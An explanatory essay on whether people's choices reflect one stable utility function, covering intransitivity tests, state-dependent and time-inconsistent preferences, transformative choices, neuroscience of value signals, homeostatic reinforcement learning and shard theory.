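With five or fewer options, some mixture of strict rankings can produce the choices if and only if these inequalities hold for every triple. Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment, in which eight people chose 20 times between each pair of five gambles. Tversky had selected the eight from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to cycles, and he reported that they were intransitive. Regenwetter and colleagues counted 110 later studies that took this as established. In their test, only one of the eight broke the inequalities by more than chance could easily explain.

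They then repeated the experiment with 18 students whom they hadn't selected in this way. Each student made 818 choices among three sets of gambles: Tversky's at modern prices, one with equal average winnings, and one with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. That gave 54 sets of choices, three for each student. Two sets, both from the same student, broke the inequalities significantly, but at the usual 5 per cent threshold we would expect up to two or three to do so by chance. In simulations, the test caught about 77 per cent of artificial choosers who broke the inequalities. *Risky decision making*, which reviews the dispute over Tversky's analysis, reports that other attempts to replicate his pattern also failed.

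A person can pass the test without having orderly preferences. Someone who tosses a coin for every choice scores ½ + ½ − ½ = ½ on each triple and passes easily. So does someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A half the time and the reverse the other half, even though their preferences are intransitive at every moment. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also fit their data, but they prefer the transitive mixture because it is simpler and more restrictive. They also had to assume that repeated choices were independent, and they put other gambles between the repetitions to make people forget their earlier answers.

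The students had to pick one gamble every time, so they couldn't report that they valued two gambles equally or couldn't compare them. Regenwetter and colleagues regard this as a flaw in nearly all such experiments. A person who is torn between two gambles will pick each about half the time, and when choices are split that evenly, small samples can easily produce cycles by chance.

The results undermine the inference from a cycle in someone's total choices to a cycle in her preferences. They are compatible with a person having many rankings, since the test allows all 120 possible orderings of five gambles, in any proportions. But many rankings need not mean many objectives. Jim's adviser has three rankings and only wants a short walk, and one utility function that takes her starting point as an input describes her completely. Jim could learn her starting point by asking where she had been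 teaching. In the gambling experiment, the students sat at the same screen throughout, and nobody knows what made them switch rankings.

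## Objectives that change over time

For Jim's adviser, only the starting point changed. Over months and years, much more about a person can change, and only some of those changes are in what she wants.

Suppose Ana has bought a ham sandwich every working day for a year, and today she doesn't. If she had a huge breakfast, her state has changed. If she heard that the shop's fridge is broken, her beliefs have changed. If she has become a vegetarian, her objective has changed. In a fourth case, she resolves on Sunday to bring her own lunch but buys the sandwich at noon on Monday anyway. She is no hungrier than she expected and has learned nothing. The sandwich matters more to her at noon than it did a day ahead, because she discounts things that are far off.

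One utility function can account for the effect of the huge breakfast. Suppose the sandwich is worth 8 to Ana when she's hungry and 1 when she's full, and going without is worth 2. She buys it only when she's hungry, and the function stays the same. Economists call this state-dependent utility because the function takes her condition as one of its inputs. The idea dates back to at least 1738, when Daniel Bernoulli wrote that a thousand ducats mean more to a pauper than to a rich man (quoted in Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro, 2022, *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*).

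A change in beliefs doesn't require a new function either, as with the man who switched to steak when he heard about the frog's legs. To tell these cases apart, we can try undoing the change. Ana should go back to ham if she skips breakfast or the shop mends its fridge, but neither will make her go back if she has become a vegetarian.

### The case for stable tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed treating tastes as the same from year to year and from person to person. They wanted economists to explain nearly all changes in behaviour by changes in prices or incomes, not in tastes.

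Stigler and Becker had to broaden the idea of a price to make their argument. In their theory, people use goods, time and skill to produce the things they really want, and the price that matters is the cost of producing one more unit. For example, people often say that the more good music you hear, the more you like it. In Stigler and Becker's account, a listener, Ana, wants musical appreciation, which she produces from hours of listening and from skill. Suppose an hour gives her 1 unit at first and 3 units after some years of practice. If her time is worth £12 an hour, the price of a unit falls from £12 to £4, so she consumes more of it. If she goes from 5 units a week to 24, her listening rises from 5 hours to 8, although her utility function has not changed.

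Stigler and Becker call the skill a person builds up in enjoying a good "consumption capital", and using heroin reduces it. A dose that first gave 4 units of euphoria may later give only 1, so each unit costs four times as much. A user who still wants 3 units at that price goes from one dose to three and gets less euphoria than before. The theory predicts that a tax would barely reduce addicts' use of a drug like heroin, but would substantially cut the use of a beneficially addictive good such as music, which builds up consumption capital.

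Stigler and Becker think we should judge the assumption that tastes are stable by how much it explains. They don't claim to have proved it, and they admit it's easy to list things it doesn't explain yet. The weak point is that nobody can see consumption capital, so a defender can assume whatever amount fits. With music we can at least measure the skill separately. If Ana listens more every year and still can't tell an oboe from a clarinet, the explanation looks wrong. Her vegetarianism is harder to test. We could say that she now produces "a clear conscience" and that ham has become an inefficient way to do it, but it's difficult to think of anything that would count against this.

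### Hungry starlings

Biologists can test for a change of state more directly, because they control what their animals eat. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, gave starlings a choice between a large amount of food after a long wait and a small amount after a short wait. Both options gave half a unit of food per second of waiting. The birds also trained with one of two decoys, which gave only a quarter of a unit per second. But a minute passed between feeding opportunities whatever a bird chose. With that minute included, one decoy gave more food per second than the other, so it left the birds better fed.

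Six birds ate only what the options gave them. Their preference between the two main options tended to shift with the decoy, and some comparisons violated regularity. Another six got extra food to even out their intake, and the shift disappeared. The researchers also produced the shift without a decoy by varying the extra food. Hungrier birds chose the larger, later meal more often.

These groups are small, so a modest effect in the second could have gone undetected. Still, the three results fit together well and suggest that the apparent irrationality was due to hunger. This explanation doesn't carry over to the human experiments with pens and flats, because people can read about a decoy without eating it. Schuck-Paim and colleagues also don't claim that it explains every inconsistency in animals.

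That study doesn't show that a starling's utility function takes its present hunger as an input. The birds trained and chose under the same feeding regime, so the study couldn't separate the effect of hunger while learning from the effect of hunger while choosing. Kacelnik and colleagues describe experiments that did. Starlings learned to peck at one symbol when they were hungry and at another after a feed. Later they preferred the symbol they had learned when hungry, whether or not they were hungry when they chose. Experiments with pigeons, fish and grasshoppers gave consistent results. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* also reports that monkeys' preferences seemed stable across different levels of hunger.

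Preferences also depended on which alternative an option had been paired with during learning. Starlings were indifferent between a 10-second wait and a 14-second wait when the 10-second wait had been the worse option in its training pair and the 14-second wait had been the better option in a different pair.

So a single function can still describe the birds, but its inputs must include how hungry they were when they learned about each option. The more of the birds' history we include, the closer we get to a function of whole histories, which could fit any behavior. This version is still testable because the experimenters set the birds' hunger before observing any choices.

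### Plans that reverse

Stigler and Becker also doubted that discounting the future explained any significant behaviour. Strotz (1955) had already given a reason to disagree in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, which showed that someone who makes the best plan today generally won't follow it later, even if everything turns out as she expected.

Suppose Ana values a sum of money at

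value = amount / (1 + days until she gets it).

Researchers who study animal behaviour often use a formula of this form, with the delay in seconds. Ana can have 10 on one date or 15 two days later.

| Days until the smaller sum | Value of 10 | Value of 15, two days later |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 0 | 10.00 | 5.00 |

Ten days ahead, she plans to wait for the 15. Three days ahead she is indifferent, and on the day itself she takes the 10, although nothing has changed except the time. The psychiatrist Ainslie, in *“Eyes open” self-control*, counts a change of mind as impulsive only if the person has no new information about what the options are worth.

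Strotz proved that a person avoids such reversals only if she discounts at a constant rate, so that each day of delay multiplies the value by the same factor *k*. The 15 is then worth 1.5 × k² times as much as the 10, however far away both are. This ratio is 1.215 if *k* is 0.9, so Ana always waits, and 0.96 if *k* is 0.8, so she never waits.

Whether one utility function can describe Ana when she reverses her plan depends on what we count as an outcome. If the outcomes are "10 on 1 June" and "15 on 3 June", she ranks them one way on 22 May and the other way on 1 June, so no fixed ranking fits both days. If they are "10 now" and "15 in two days", a single formula describes her on every date. Strotz illustrates the difference with a glass of champagne on 26 September. He may look forward to it because that day is his birthday or because it is soon, and only the second reason gets stronger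 as the day approaches.

Someone who knows she reverses her plans can try to allow for it. Suppose Ana can have 9 today, 16 tomorrow or 30 the day after. Today she values these at 9, 8 and 10, so she plans to wait for the 30. Tomorrow the 16 will be worth 16 to her and the 30 only 15, so she will take the 16. If she doesn't foresee this, she is what Strotz called a "spendthrift" and later economists call naive.

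A sophisticated Ana foresees that she won't wait for the 30. That leaves 9 today or 16 tomorrow, which she now values at 8, so she takes the 9, even though it is the smallest of the three sums. Strotz called this consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those you will actually follow.

She would do better if she could bind herself today to wait, which Strotz called precommitment. He mentioned savings clubs with poor rates of interest, and his own decision to have his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He thought people would do this more often if they weren't unsure about their future tastes and opportunities, which gives them a reason to keep their options open. (Whether other people can exploit someone whose aims change is a question for later.)

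### Two objectives with different discount rates

A constant discount rate keeps one objective consistent, but it isn't enough for a person with two. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows this with an agent who can either work or play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5, and each day of delay multiplies its value by 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3, but its factor is 0.9, because the benefits of work come later anyway. Suppose Ana has these two objectives and adds up their values for each plan.

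| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But she faces the same table every day, so she ends up always playing, which is the worst plan on the list.

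To stick to her plan, Ana has to remember the weights she used when she made it. Today she multiplies the value of tomorrow's play by 0.5 and the value of tomorrow's work by 0.9. If she keeps those weights tomorrow, working forever is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so she works. The weight on work relative to play has then grown by a factor of 1.8. After two days the factor is 3.24, and after ten days it is about 357.

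This is why we can't merge the two objectives into one reward that depends only on her present situation and what she does in it. Every day looks the same, but the weights are different. Pitis proves that the problem is general. Assume that each objective meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that the combined preferences do too, and that they are indifferent between two prospects whenever every objective is. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the combined value is then a sum of the separate values with fixed weights. Now add that today's preferences about tomorrow must match tomorrow's own. If γ is the combined discount factor, this requires

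(weight on play) × 0.5 = (weight on play) × γ
(weight on work) × 0.9 = (weight on work) × γ.

Since the discount factor γ can't be both 0.5 and 0.9, one of the objectives would need to have zero weight. If both had the same discount factor, there would be no difficulty.

A single function can describe Ana if the weights are allowed to depend on the past. This requires only one extra number per objective, carried forward as part of her situation. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) argue in *It's a matter of timescale* that the main methods for training AI systems on several objectives still don't address a related problem, in which different effects on the user's utility occur on different timescales within one task.

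The drawback of this kind of consistency is that the first day's preferences govern every later day. Pitis objects that people shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' preferences, and suggests letting the influence of earlier preferences fade. In one example, an agent gradually comes to want only an occasional day of play. If only present preferences count, it plays for five days and then every tenth day, a plan worth 2.635 by the first day's standard. If earlier preferences keep 90 per cent of their influence at each step, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. This plan is worth 3.105 by the same standard, not far below the maximum of 3.2, and the agent still ends up playing only as often as it has come to want.

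### How much people change

That last example includes a real change of objective, and we'd like to know how common such changes are. In 2015 the economists Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger reported on about 250 people who had chosen between sooner and later payments in two successive years. The group's overall choices looked the same in both years, and individuals' answers in the first year correlated with their answers in the second at roughly 0.5.

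A correlation of 0.5 could mean that many people changed, or that the measure is noisy. Noise lowers the correlation however soon you repeat the test, while real change should lower it further the longer you wait. As with the risk-taking tasks, much of the change in scores is probably noise.

People seem to change over a decade. In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published surveys of more than 19,000 adults about their personalities, values and tastes. At every age, people reported more change in the past ten years than they expected in the next ten. On average they would pay $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see the band they had loved ten years ago. People may exaggerate how different they used to be, so the surveys are better evidence that people underestimate future change than of how much they change.

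### A manager who learns to like production

Changing what you want sounds like a failing, but it can help someone whose picture of the world is wrong. The political scientists Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod made this argument in 1984 with a model of a factory manager, who decides how many hours of labour, *x*, go into production. The rest go into maintenance. In one version with easy numbers, the true output is

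y = −x² + 100x − 800,

where the 800 is lost to pilfering. The manager doesn't know about the pilfering. She believes that output is −x² + bx, and after each round she works out *b* from what the factory produced, as y/x + x. She then sets *x* to b/2, which would be best if she were right. She settles on 40 hours and an output of 1,600, although 50 hours would produce 1,700. Nothing tells her to change, because at 40 hours her mistaken formula predicts the output exactly.

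Cohen and Axelrod let the manager also care about production labour for its own sake, at a rate of *w* per hour. She now sets *x* to (b + w)/2, and after each round she updates *w*:

new w = old w + (xₜ − xₜ₋₁)/|xₜ| × Dₜ/xₜ.

Here xₜ is this round's hours, xₜ₋₁ is last round's hours, and the surprise Dₜ is the utility she got minus the utility she expected. So if she raises the hours and gets more utility than she expected, she comes to like production more.

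Suppose she starts at 20 hours with *w* at 0. The factory makes 800, so she estimates *b* at 60 and tries 30 hours, expecting 900, but gets 1,300. The surprise of 400 raises *w* by ⅓ × 400/30, or about 4.4. After a few more rounds *w* settles near 6, she uses about 44 hours, and the factory makes about 1,663. She has recovered more than 60 of the 100 units she was losing because of her mistake. We have to judge her by output because she could raise her own utility just by enjoying her work more.

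The result depends on where she starts and how large the hidden loss is. If the pilfering costs only 100 and she starts at 2 hours, the large first surprise raises *w* to 42. She ends at about 71 hours and an output of 1,947, while a manager with fixed utility would have reached 2,399. The result also depends on her never questioning the form of her model. With the figures from two rounds, she could solve for both the 100 and the 800 and go straight to 50 hours. Changing her utility makes up for a correction to her beliefs that she can't make. We can call this a benefit only because we judge her by output, and that standard stays fixed.

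### Choosing to become someone else

People sometimes make choices that they know will change what they care about, unlike the manager, who doesn't decide to like production. The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks standard decision theory can't guide such choices. Her example in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) is the choice to have a child. Ana has never had a child, so on Paul's view she can't know what it would be like for her, and she can't give that outcome a utility. Paul concludes that if Ana decides by imagining what it would be like, as most people would try to do, her choice isn't rational, whether she has the child or not. The argument doesn't cover someone who decides on other grounds, such as a promise to a partner.

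The main reply is that Ana doesn't need to know what parenthood would be like. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that new experiences resemble familiar ones, often closely enough for us to assign probabilities to how much we would like them. Ana has looked after her nephews and gone without sleep. If she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that parenthood would be worth 8 to her and a 40 per cent chance that it would be worth 3, its expected utility is 6, which she can compare with the 5 she gives to staying childless. This reply seems right as far as it goes, since expected utility theory is meant to handle this kind of ignorance. Her probabilities may be inaccurate, but most people face the same problem when they change careers.

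The reply doesn't help with the other half of the problem. Villiger explains in *Transformative Experience* that Paul thinks such experiences can also radically change a person's point of view. The philosopher Bykvist asks whether someone deciding about parenthood should consult her present, career-driven self or the family-oriented person she expects to become. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) imagines Dracula offering to make you a vampire. The vampires you talk to all recommend it, but they may do so only because of tastes they acquired when they became vampires.

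Richard Pettigrew, also a philosopher, proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that at any time you should maximise a weighted average of the utilities of your past, present and future selves. In a simplified example without past selves, Ana now assigns a utility of 3 to having a child and 7 to staying childless. As a parent she would assign 9 to having the child, and if she stayed childless she would still assign 7 to that. With equal weights, having the child averages 6 and staying childless 7, so she should stay childless. If her present self gets less than a third of the weight, she should have the child.

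So the answer can depend on the weights, and it isn't clear what should determine them. A more basic objection is that the 9 and the 3 come from different people's scales. The units of each scale are arbitrary, so we could double all the parent's numbers. Having the child would then average 10.5 and easily be the best option. Pettigrew needs some way to compare utilities between selves, and choices alone don't provide one. Strotz had met the same problem in 1955. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest always controls the money and one brother dies each year, and concluded that it made no sense to ask what "the consumer" wanted.

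## Whether the brain uses one scale of value

We can't tell from Ana's choices alone whether having a child would matter more to her as a parent than it does now. We might be able to tell from a recording of her brain, if her brain gave each outcome a number and she chose the outcome with the highest one. Her utility function would then be something she computes, and not only a representation of her choices. Many neuroscientists think the brain does work roughly like this. They call the scale a "common currency" because the brain could use it to compare food, money, company and everything else.

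### Monkeys choosing juice

In 2006 the neurobiologists Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. They first used the choices to work out what each juice was worth relative to the other. If a monkey chooses one drop of grape over two of apple, chooses four of apple over one of grape, and is indifferent between one of grape and three of apple, then a drop of grape is worth three drops of apple to that monkey.

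They then looked for neurons whose firing followed these values and found three groups. "Offer value" cells fired according to the value of one of the juices on offer. "Chosen juice" cells fired according to which juice the monkey took. "Chosen value" cells fired according to how much the chosen drink was worth, whichever juice it was. In our example, a chosen value cell would fire about equally for one drop of grape and three drops of apple. Those drinks differ in taste and volume, so the obvious thing they share is their value to the monkey. The cells' firing also didn't depend on which side a juice appeared on. According to Washington University in St. Louis, where Padoa-Schioppa runs a laboratory, many later studies replicated the findings.

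The region contains both the inputs to the decision and its result, so it may be where the monkey compares the values. Researchers have tested this by interfering with the region. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak electrical stimulation disrupted the comparison without altering the values of the offers. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) switched off a similar region in mice, and the relative value of the juices then changed erratically.

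Other experiments point the other way. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) states its result in its title, though it concerns a different part of the region from the mouse study. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between things they have already tried. They suggest that it represents how a task or environment is structured, and that animals use this to predict outcomes, including their value. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) adds that value signals also occur in several other regions, and that interfering with these regions also changes choices. There is fairly good evidence that these neurons help animals choose, but the scale, if there is one, may not be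 confined to one region.

### People in scanners

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people, so most of the human evidence comes from functional MRI, which estimates activity in each part of the brain from blood oxygen. In *The root of all value*, Levy and Glimcher (2012) combined the results of many such studies and concluded that the main area representing value on a common scale is part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the front of the brain.

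*Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023), which is sceptical about a common currency, reports that in these studies activity in this area and in the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, increased with the value people placed on money, smells, tastes, faces and natural scenes. One study also found that activity in part of the area tracked the rate at which people traded money for a look at an attractive face. This is better evidence for a common currency than overlap alone, because it connects the signal to a trade between two unlike goods.

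Overlap alone is weak evidence because a scanner averages over many neurons. Some could respond only to food and their neighbours only to money, and the scan would still show activity in the same area for both. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* (2017) raises the further problem that valuable things also attract attention. A chance to win £50 is both better and more striking than a chance to win £1. A threatened loss of £50 is more striking but worse than a threatened loss of £1, so experiments that include losses can separate value from attention. Many early experiments used only rewards.

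### The case against stored values

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that brain activity correlates with value but dispute the usual explanation. They use "value" to mean a single number for what an item is worth, on a scale that covers every kind of good and doesn't depend on the alternatives. They grant that the brain can probably work out such numbers when it has to, but deny that it normally chooses this way.

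The first objection is that the neurons may represent the identity of each option rather than its value. Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex fire more for better options, some fire less, and most show no relation to value. Suppose an experiment uses three options and each neuron's firing rates rank them in a random order. Of the six possible orders, one runs from worst to best and another from best to worst, so a third of the neurons would seem to track value by chance.

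This objection is weaker against the juice experiments, which varied the amount of juice as well as the type. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) also reviews some older findings that are hard to reconcile with the objection. Neurons that responded to the smell associated with a juice responded less after the animal had drunk its fill of that juice. The smell still signalled the same juice, but the animal presumably wanted that juice less.

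Another objection is that the signals depend on the alternatives. In a 1999 experiment, neurons responded weakly to an option when it was paired with a better one and strongly when it was paired with a worse one. Offer value cells also adjust to the range of offers. For example, a cell that fires at most 20 times a second would fire 10 times a second for 2 drops if the offers went up to 4 drops, but only 4 times a second if they went up to 10. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) found that the monkeys' preferences stayed the same when the range changed, so the brain must correct for the adjustment somewhere. The brain could still use a common scale, but we couldn't infer a value from the firing rate without also knowing the range, which makes it harder to compare Ana's present utilities with those of her future self.

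Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If two pictures each promise 0.1 ml of juice, showing them together for the first time should produce the same value signal as a familiar picture that promises 0.2 ml. There would be no reason to expect this from neurons that only identify pictures. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had run this test.

They also point out that researchers can make people choose an item more often just by drawing attention to it, and that this changes activity in the orbitofrontal cortex. A defender of a single scale of value can say that the attention made the item more valuable. But if anything that changes a choice counts as changing the value, then finding neurons whose activity varies with "value" only means finding neurons whose activity varies with choice. Redescribing outcomes raises the same problem, and recording from neurons doesn't solve it.

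### Learning what to do without learning what it's worth

If people don't store values, they need some other way to learn from experience. Hayden and Niv suggest that the brain learns directly which actions to take. The actor-critic method of reinforcement learning works this way. The critic estimates how much reward to expect from a situation, averaged over the actions the learner tends to take there. The actor has a weight for each action and raises it when the action turns out better than the critic expected.

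Suppose four actions give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. If the actor starts by choosing at random, the critic's estimate settles at 2.25 drops. The first action falls short of this by 1.25, so the actor takes it less often. The third and fourth exceed it by 0.75, so the actor takes them more often. As the choices improve, the estimate rises towards 3, and the second action falls short by nearly a whole drop. The actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then gets as much juice as possible, but its weights don't show that the fourth action is just as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

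If we took the third action away, a learner that had stored values would switch to the fourth at once, while the actor would have to start learning again.

An experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues in 2015 gives some support to the second kind. People learned which of two options was more likely to win them something, and separately which of two others was less likely to lose them something. They then chose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing options. Suppose the first wins 50p a quarter of the time and the second loses 50p a quarter of the time. The first is better, but people tended to choose the second. Hayden and Niv explain this by saying that people had learned to pick the second option and to avoid the first.

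People might instead have stored each option's value relative to the average of its pair. If the other winning option pays 50p three quarters of the time, the winning pair averages 25p, and the worse option is 12.5p below that. Likewise, the better losing option is 12.5p above the average of the losing pair. A learner that stored these numbers would also make the mistake. It would have a scale of value, but the zero point would differ between contexts, so it couldn't use the scale to compare options across them.

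Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies that even the actor depends on a common scale. To decide whether an action went better than expected, the learner has to add up the rewards and costs of every kind that followed. The learner therefore uses a common scale during learning, even if not when choosing. This seems right, and Hayden and Niv concede a version of it. But it leaves a much weaker claim, since a person who has finished learning might then have no values for her options, only habits that values once shaped.

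Sripada also asks how a brain could manage so many trade-offs without a common scale. With 100 kinds of goods, it could store either 100 values or a separate comparison for each of the 4,950 pairs. If it stored comparisons, it would have to revise 99 of them whenever one good went bad. This is a reason to expect some kind of scale, although simple rules can also avoid storing every pair.

Sripada adds that a common currency in the brain need not obey the axioms of expected utility theory. If Ana's brain gives the nice pen a higher number when the plain pen is next to it, she uses a single scale but still violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. So even conclusive evidence of a common currency wouldn't show that she has one stable utility function.

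### Choosing the worst snack

In most of these experiments, people were trying to pick the best option, so the most rewarding option was also the most useful one for the task. The experiments therefore couldn't show whether brain activity followed reward or usefulness. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated the two by sometimes asking people to pick the worst option. In that case, brain activity should still be higher for delicious snacks than for nasty ones if it follows reward, but higher for nasty ones if it follows usefulness.

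Frömer and colleagues found, in three behavioural studies and one in a scanner, that usefulness for the current goal explained choices and brain activity better than reward did. They also found separate signals of reward, so the brain seems to keep track of how good things are. But we can't tell whether many earlier studies measured reward or usefulness for the goal.

People may also differ in how they compare options. Ana could compare a well-paid job with long hours to another job by working out an overall value for each, or by comparing the salaries and the hours separately. *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions* (Le Houcq Corbi and Soutschek, 2024) reports that activity in the striatum matched whichever method best explained a person's choices. A drug that blocks dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, made people rely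 less on their usual method. If this holds up, whether the brain compares overall values may depend on the person.

### Value as distance from a set point

So far we have assumed that juice is rewarding. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield (2019) observe that the world doesn't award points the way a video game does. An animal gets only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and must somehow work out what they're worth to it.

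Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the body's set points, the levels at which it tries to keep things like temperature and blood sugar. They define an animal's drive as its overall distance from them:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current level of the first need, h₁* is its set point, and *n* and *m* determine how sharply the drive grows with the distance. An outcome's reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive.

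Suppose an animal is 4 units short of food and 2 short of water, and each meal or drink supplies one unit. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, its drive is √(4⁴ + 2⁴) = 16.49. A meal would reduce this to √(3⁴ + 2⁴) = 9.85, so the meal is worth 6.64. The table shows what happens as it eats.

| Shortage (food, water) | Drive | Reward for a meal | Reward for a drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 16.49 | 6.64 | 0.46 |
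| (3, 2) | 9.85 | 4.19 | 0.79 |
| (2, 2) | 5.66 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| (1, 2) | 4.12 | 0.12 | 2.71 |

The animal begins by looking for food and ends by looking for water. One fixed function produces all of this behaviour, though an observer might say that the animal's objective had changed, or that a hungry self had been replaced by a thirsty one. The value of a drink rises from 0.46 to 2.71 as the animal's hunger falls, even though its thirst stays the same, because strong hunger makes other needs count for less. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence of this effect in real animals, such as hunger suppressing sexual behaviour.

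They also prove that an animal that discounts future rewards gets the most reward by keeping its drive as low as it can, with nearer moments counting for more. We can see why by adding up the rewards step by step. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, and D₀ is the drive at the start, the total over an endless future is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The animal can't change D₀, so it can increase the total only by reducing the later drives. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the second term vanishes. The total reward over any fixed period then depends only on the animal's drive at the start and at the end, so starving for a week and eating at the end would earn as much as eating regularly, if the drive started and finished at the same levels.

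The theory can explain some behaviour that looks like planning. In one experiment, animals got a signal before each injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the researchers gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the animal learns to warm itself at the signal because this keeps its temperature closer to the set point over the following hours.

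Saccharin is harder to explain, because animals will work for it although it has no calories. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals estimate from taste how much a food will help, and that saccharin misleads them. An assumption like that could explain away almost any result, but this one has some independent support. Thirsty animals learned to work for water in the mouth but not for water delivered straight to the stomach. When they stopped working, however, depended on the total amount of water they had received by either route.

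Juechems and Summerfield extend the idea from hunger and thirst to goals such as status, health and financial security. If a student decides to become a lawyer, for example, studying becomes rewarding because it brings her closer to that goal. In their account, each need stays separate instead of being converted into a common currency, and the most pressing one tends to determine the choice. They predict that people will prefer a mixture to more of the same thing. In the table, an animal short of 2 units each of food and water would get 4.24 from a meal and a drink but 1.66 from two meals.

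Ordinary utility functions also predict this if each extra meal is worth less than the last. The homeostatic formula, too, puts food and water on one scale at its final step, because it has to combine two distances into one drive. It adds to a standard utility function an account of where the numbers come from and how they change with the body.

One test of the extension asked people to run a virtual zoo that paid according to whichever animal they had fewer of, lions or elephants. With 2 lions and 6 elephants they earned 2 units, so another elephant would have earned them nothing. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed how far a choice corrected the imbalance, not the total number of animals. But the payment rule made balance profitable, so a brain with a single scale would also have learned to prefer a third lion to a seventh elephant. Juechems and Summerfield accept that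 converting both animals into money limits what the study can show, and that people do some things simply because they like them, such as eating more dessert when they're full.

### One learner for each need

An animal with several needs could learn about them together or separately. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches in a simulated grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. The agent had four internal levels that slowly ran down. It could see only the squares around it, and it had 30,000 steps to learn to keep every level near 5.

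The unified agent was a single neural network that learned from one reward, computed with Keramati and Gutkin's formula. The modular agent had four smaller networks, which together had about as many adjustable parameters as the single network. Each learned from the reward for one need and scored every possible move. The agent added up the four scores for each move and usually took the move with the highest total.

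The unified agent needed a period of random moves to learn well, while the modular agent did as well or better with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues think this is because a move that serves one need also exposes the other modules to new places. If the agent crosses the grid for food, for example, it may find water on the way. The modular agent also reached stable levels sooner.

Halfway through another run, the researchers fixed one of the four levels at 20, a value neither agent had experienced. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, but the unified agent lost control of them and didn't clearly recover.

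The reward formula could explain much of that last difference. A level stuck at 20 is 15 away from its set point, and it adds 15⁴ = 50,625 under the square root. If the unified agent then moves another level from 1 unit away to exactly right, its reward is √50,626 − √50,625, or about 0.002. The corresponding module in the other agent still gets 1. So the unified agent may have failed because one need it couldn't meet left almost no reward for meeting the others, and a different way of combining the needs might have prevented this. Even before a level got stuck, the two agents had slightly different objectives, because adding up four separate rewards differs from applying the formula to all four needs at once.

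A fuller study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), repeated the comparison in a variety of simulated environments. The modular agents again explored without prompting and coped better with change, and they also kept their levels steadier as the number of needs grew. The study suggests that this may be why people have long described themselves as having "multiple selves", which is a lot to infer from a simulation. The results give a reason why evolution might have favoured separate learners, but they don't show whether the brain has them. The 2022 agent still used a common scale, because it added up its modules' scores, but it combined the needs when choosing a move rather than when computing the reward.

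### Shard theory

Shard theory, which the AI safety researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, goes further and treats a person's values as a collection of learned habits of thought. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, defines a "shard" as an influence on decisions that forms through past rewards and becomes active in certain contexts.

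Suppose Ana tells a joke and her friend smiles. The smile is rewarding, so her brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to see the friend and thinking of the joke. After many such evenings, seeing her friends makes those thoughts more likely. At a funeral the usual cues are missing and other shards are active, so she speaks quietly. On this theory, joking may never occur to her, and she doesn't look up the value of joking at funerals and find that it's low.

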